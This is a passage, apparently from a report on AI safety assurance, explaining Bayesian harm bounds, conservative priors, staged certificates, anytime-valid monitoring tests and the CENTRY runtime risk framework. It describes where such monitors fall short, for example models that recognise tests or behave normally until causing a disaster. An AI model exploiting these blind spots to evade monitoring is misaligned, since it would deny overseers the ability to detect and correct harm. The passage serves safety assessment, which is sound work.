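The posterior-weighted average prediction is 1.2%. With α at 5%, c must be below 1.25%, so all four theories remain and the bound is 40%. With α at 10%, c can be just below 2.5%, which excludes Theory 4 and lowers the bound to 3%. A small change in the accepted error rate can therefore decide whether an action goes ahead.

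Observations don't have to be independent, which makes the result attractive for AI agents, whose actions depend on what came before. But the theories must form a list, which can be infinitely long, and the true theory must be on it with a prior above zero. Choosing c also requires a lower limit on that prior. Nobody can verify these conditions for a system that acts in the open world.

A simpler version of the result uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. It requires independent observations from a fixed distribution and theories that all differ. After enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than that theory predicts, but the result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

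Bengio and colleagues tested both versions in a small game in which an agent chose among ten options and the game "exploded" if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules with equal priors, so a bound with α at 5% requires c to be below about one in 20,000. When c was very low, the method rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. When c was high, explosions were frequent, and the method usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

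A model of the real world would need far more theories than a computer could check one by one, so developers would have to approximate the posteriors with machine learning. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the approximation errors as an open problem. For now, the result is more useful for designing a cautious filter for an agent's actions than for proving that an existing system is safe.

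### When every reasonable prior has to agree

Regulators may be able to defend one belief about a system but not a full prior. Software-reliability researchers, including Littlewood, developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states that belief, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose evidence about a filter's design makes an assessor 90% confident that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The regulator wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where a clean run is least able to rule it out. After n clean trials, the confidence is at least:

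0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 clean trials, compared with 2,995 for a test that uses no prior belief. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, it takes 3,270. (The two kinds of 95% differ, since one is a degree of belief and the other is an error rate over repeated tests.)

The assessor's worst-case confidence in the original claim of one in 10,000 stays at 90%, however many clean trials are run, unless someone can justify a more detailed prior. This is because one of the allowed priors puts all the remaining doubt just above that rate, where a clean run is almost as likely as it would be if the claim were true.

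If a regulator issues a certificate only when every prior in a range supports it, the result depends on the most pessimistic prior. Suppose the range runs from a 10% to a 50% belief that a model is unsafe, and the regulator needs the odds to fall to 1 to 100. For the 50% prior, the evidence must cut the odds a hundredfold. In the earlier example of models that recognise every test, clean tests could cut the odds only fivefold, so the regulator would refuse the certificate. It could issue one only if other evidence had already brought every prior in the range below about 5%.

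The range of views is hard to choose. No evidence will be enough if it includes certainty that the model is unsafe, but requiring agreement adds little if it includes only optimists. OpenAI's veto is similar in that one unconvinced reviewer can stop a training run, so its strictness depends on who the reviewers are.

### Provisional certificates

A regulator that can't settle a question before release could issue a certificate that applies to limited use and lapses if monitoring stops or reveals a problem. OpenAI already divides its work into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

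For common harms, a regulator could base the size of each stage on the evidence from earlier ones. Suppose it will accept an average of ten harmful answers per stage. After 3,000 harmful requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the next stage could include 10,000 harmful requests. If those also produce no failures, the bound after all 13,000 requests is about 0.023%, and the next stage could include about 43,000. This assumes that early users resemble later ones, which is doubtful because a public release attracts more attackers.

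Stages could also follow a model's capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not settle how the requirement would be enforced.

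Checking results after every stage or every day is a form of retesting, and "anytime-valid" tests allow for it. One such test reverses the likelihood ratio from the earlier sequential test. Suppose the certificate permits a failure rate of 1%, and the regulator wants an alarm if the rate rises to 5%. A monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each failure and by 0.95/0.99 (about 0.96) after each success, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. As long as the chance of failure on each request is at most 1%, given everything that happened before, the score doesn't rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone checks.

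The requests don't have to be independent, which removes one of the main problems with ordinary tests. If the failure rate is 5% from the start, the alarm takes about 90 harmful requests on average. But the score drifts down while the system works well, so if the failure rate rose to 5% after 1,000 harmful requests at 1%, the alarm would typically take about 600 requests longer. Testers can avoid this by starting a fresh score every week, but they then have to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the scores.

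Monitoring also needs someone or something to recognise failures in live use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a small set of true ones and still limits false alarms. This method could reduce human checking, but the monitor would still respond too late to harms that become visible only months later.

CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's own proposal, would adjust a system as well as watch it. It defines risk as expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up. It then divides this risk between a system's data, hardware and models, and gives each a budget. The method runs in a cycle:

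1. It predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens.
2. If they differ, it estimates which component is the likely cause.
3. It updates its risk estimates and its rules for responding.
4. It changes how the system uses the risky component, then makes new predictions.

CENTRY doesn't observe harm directly, so it has to infer risk from behaviour. If a dangerous model behaves as predicted until it causes a disaster, its earlier behaviour might show little sign of the risk. Banerjee and Raju also say that their division of risk is a practical approximation and that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible.

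They prove that risk stays within budget under stated assumptions. Any such guarantee assumes that regulation is effective, meaning that the available changes reduce the risk and do so in time. Detecting that a model has become dangerous helps little if the only replacement has the same fault or if the harm is already irreversible. Developers can test part of this assumption before release by triggering each response, such as a switch to a weaker model, and measuring how far and how quickly the harm rate falls.
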